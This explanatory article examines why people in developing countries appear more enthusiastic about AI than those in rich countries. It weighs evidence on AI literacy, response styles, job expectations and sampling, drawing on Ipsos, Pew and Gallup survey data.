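*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) compared 27 countries using Ipsos survey data on attitudes, and found that people in countries with lower average AI literacy were more willing to adopt AI. Six further studies found the same link among individuals. For example, American students who understood AI less well were more likely to use it for their assignments.

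The researchers' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. People who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they considered it less capable and less ethical. But for tasks that don't seem distinctively human, such as analysing test results, people who knew more were keener.

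That reversal could help explain why the gap between rich and developing countries is so much smaller for medical diagnosis than for making pictures. But the gap for web search is nearly as large as the one for pictures, even though few people would call a search engine magical.

In the Google survey, people in the more excited countries say they know more about AI, which seems to contradict the theory. In Nigeria, 64% said they knew a lot or some, compared with 38% in the United States. But these answers reflect confidence as well as knowledge. France and Japan have the lowest figures in the survey, 25% and 27%, although Pew found high awareness of AI in both. Tully and her colleagues measured literacy with test questions, which are a better measure of knowledge.

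Pew's results are mixed on whether people who know more about AI worry more about it. People in richer countries have heard more about AI, according to The Living Library's summary of the 2025 survey, and they are often more worried. People who are highly aware of AI are also more likely to worry about its effect on jobs, according to TechSpot. But people with less education, who probably know less about AI on average, also tend to be more concerned. In India, where awareness is low, many people gave Pew no answer and few were excited.

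AI experts don't fit the theory either. In the United States, 73% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public, The Next Web reported. Experts have chosen to work on AI and often earn their living from it, so their optimism may have little to do with knowledge. Still, the link between knowledge and attitudes depends on which people and tasks a study includes.

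### Do people in different countries answer surveys differently?

Cultures differ in how readily people agree with a statement or choose the ends of a scale. India's results look like an example, since Indians were more excited about AI than most but also the most likely to predict that it would destroy humanity by 2050 (46%).

Ipsos found in its AI Monitor that the same people often feel both excited and nervous about AI. These feelings can be consistent, since a person can think AI will either save or ruin the world. But the survey would show the same result if respondents tended to choose high answers.

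Two questions in the Google survey can help reduce the effect of such habits. Ipsos asked people to rate eight benefits of AI from 1 to 10 by how promising they were, and eight dangers by how concerning they were. Someone who tends to give high ratings should do so on both lists, so subtracting one average from the other removes most of that effect.

| Country | Average rating of benefits | Average rating of dangers | Difference |
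|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 7.78 | 6.70 | +1.08 |
| Brazil | 7.38 | 6.94 | +0.44 |
| India | 7.00 | 6.66 | +0.34 |
| South Africa | 7.25 | 7.24 | +0.01 |
| Japan | 6.22 | 6.22 | 0.00 |
| United States | 5.84 | 7.73 | −1.89 |
| Average, developing countries | 7.25 | 6.91 | +0.34 |
| Average, high-income countries | 6.51 | 7.21 | −0.70 |

A comparison of South Africa and Japan illustrates this habit. South Africans rated both AI's benefits and its dangers about one point higher than the Japanese did. On balance, the two countries see AI in much the same way, though the benefit ratings alone would make South Africans look more enthusiastic.

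Nigeria and the United States still differ greatly after the correction. Nigerians rated the benefits higher than Americans did and all eight dangers lower, a pattern that a general tendency to give high ratings can't explain. The two groups of countries also remain about one point apart. The correction wouldn't remove the effect of people sounding positive about technology to please the interviewer or sponsor, because that would raise ratings of the benefits and lower ratings of the dangers. It also doesn't account for differences in who joins online panels.

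### Which explanations have the best evidence?

Job expectations come first among the explanations because the contrast between Nigeria and the United States is equally large in two surveys with different methods. South Korea and South Africa show that job expectations can't be the whole explanation, and some people may be pessimistic about jobs partly because they already dislike AI, rather than the other way around.

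The effect of using AI ranks second among the explanations. Use and attitudes are strongly linked in both Google's and Gallup's results, but it is unclear whether use shapes attitudes or the reverse, and any effect of use would be too small to explain most of the gap. AI literacy ranks third. It has been studied more directly than the other explanations, but the country-level evidence is mixed. Differences in how people answer surveys distort individual figures, such as India's 46%, but don't explain the overall pattern.

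Confidence in technology companies correlates most strongly with excitement about AI, but it ranks below the explanations above because it is so similar to the attitude it is supposed to explain. The evidence that a shortage of professionals explains the difference is weak. A young population is the least convincing explanation, given how worried young Americans are about AI.

Sampling is better supported than any of these explanations for the average difference in excitement between rich and developing countries, because that difference disappears in Pew's 2025 survey. The main difference left to explain is that Americans and Canadians are much more worried than Nigerians, Indians and South Koreans.
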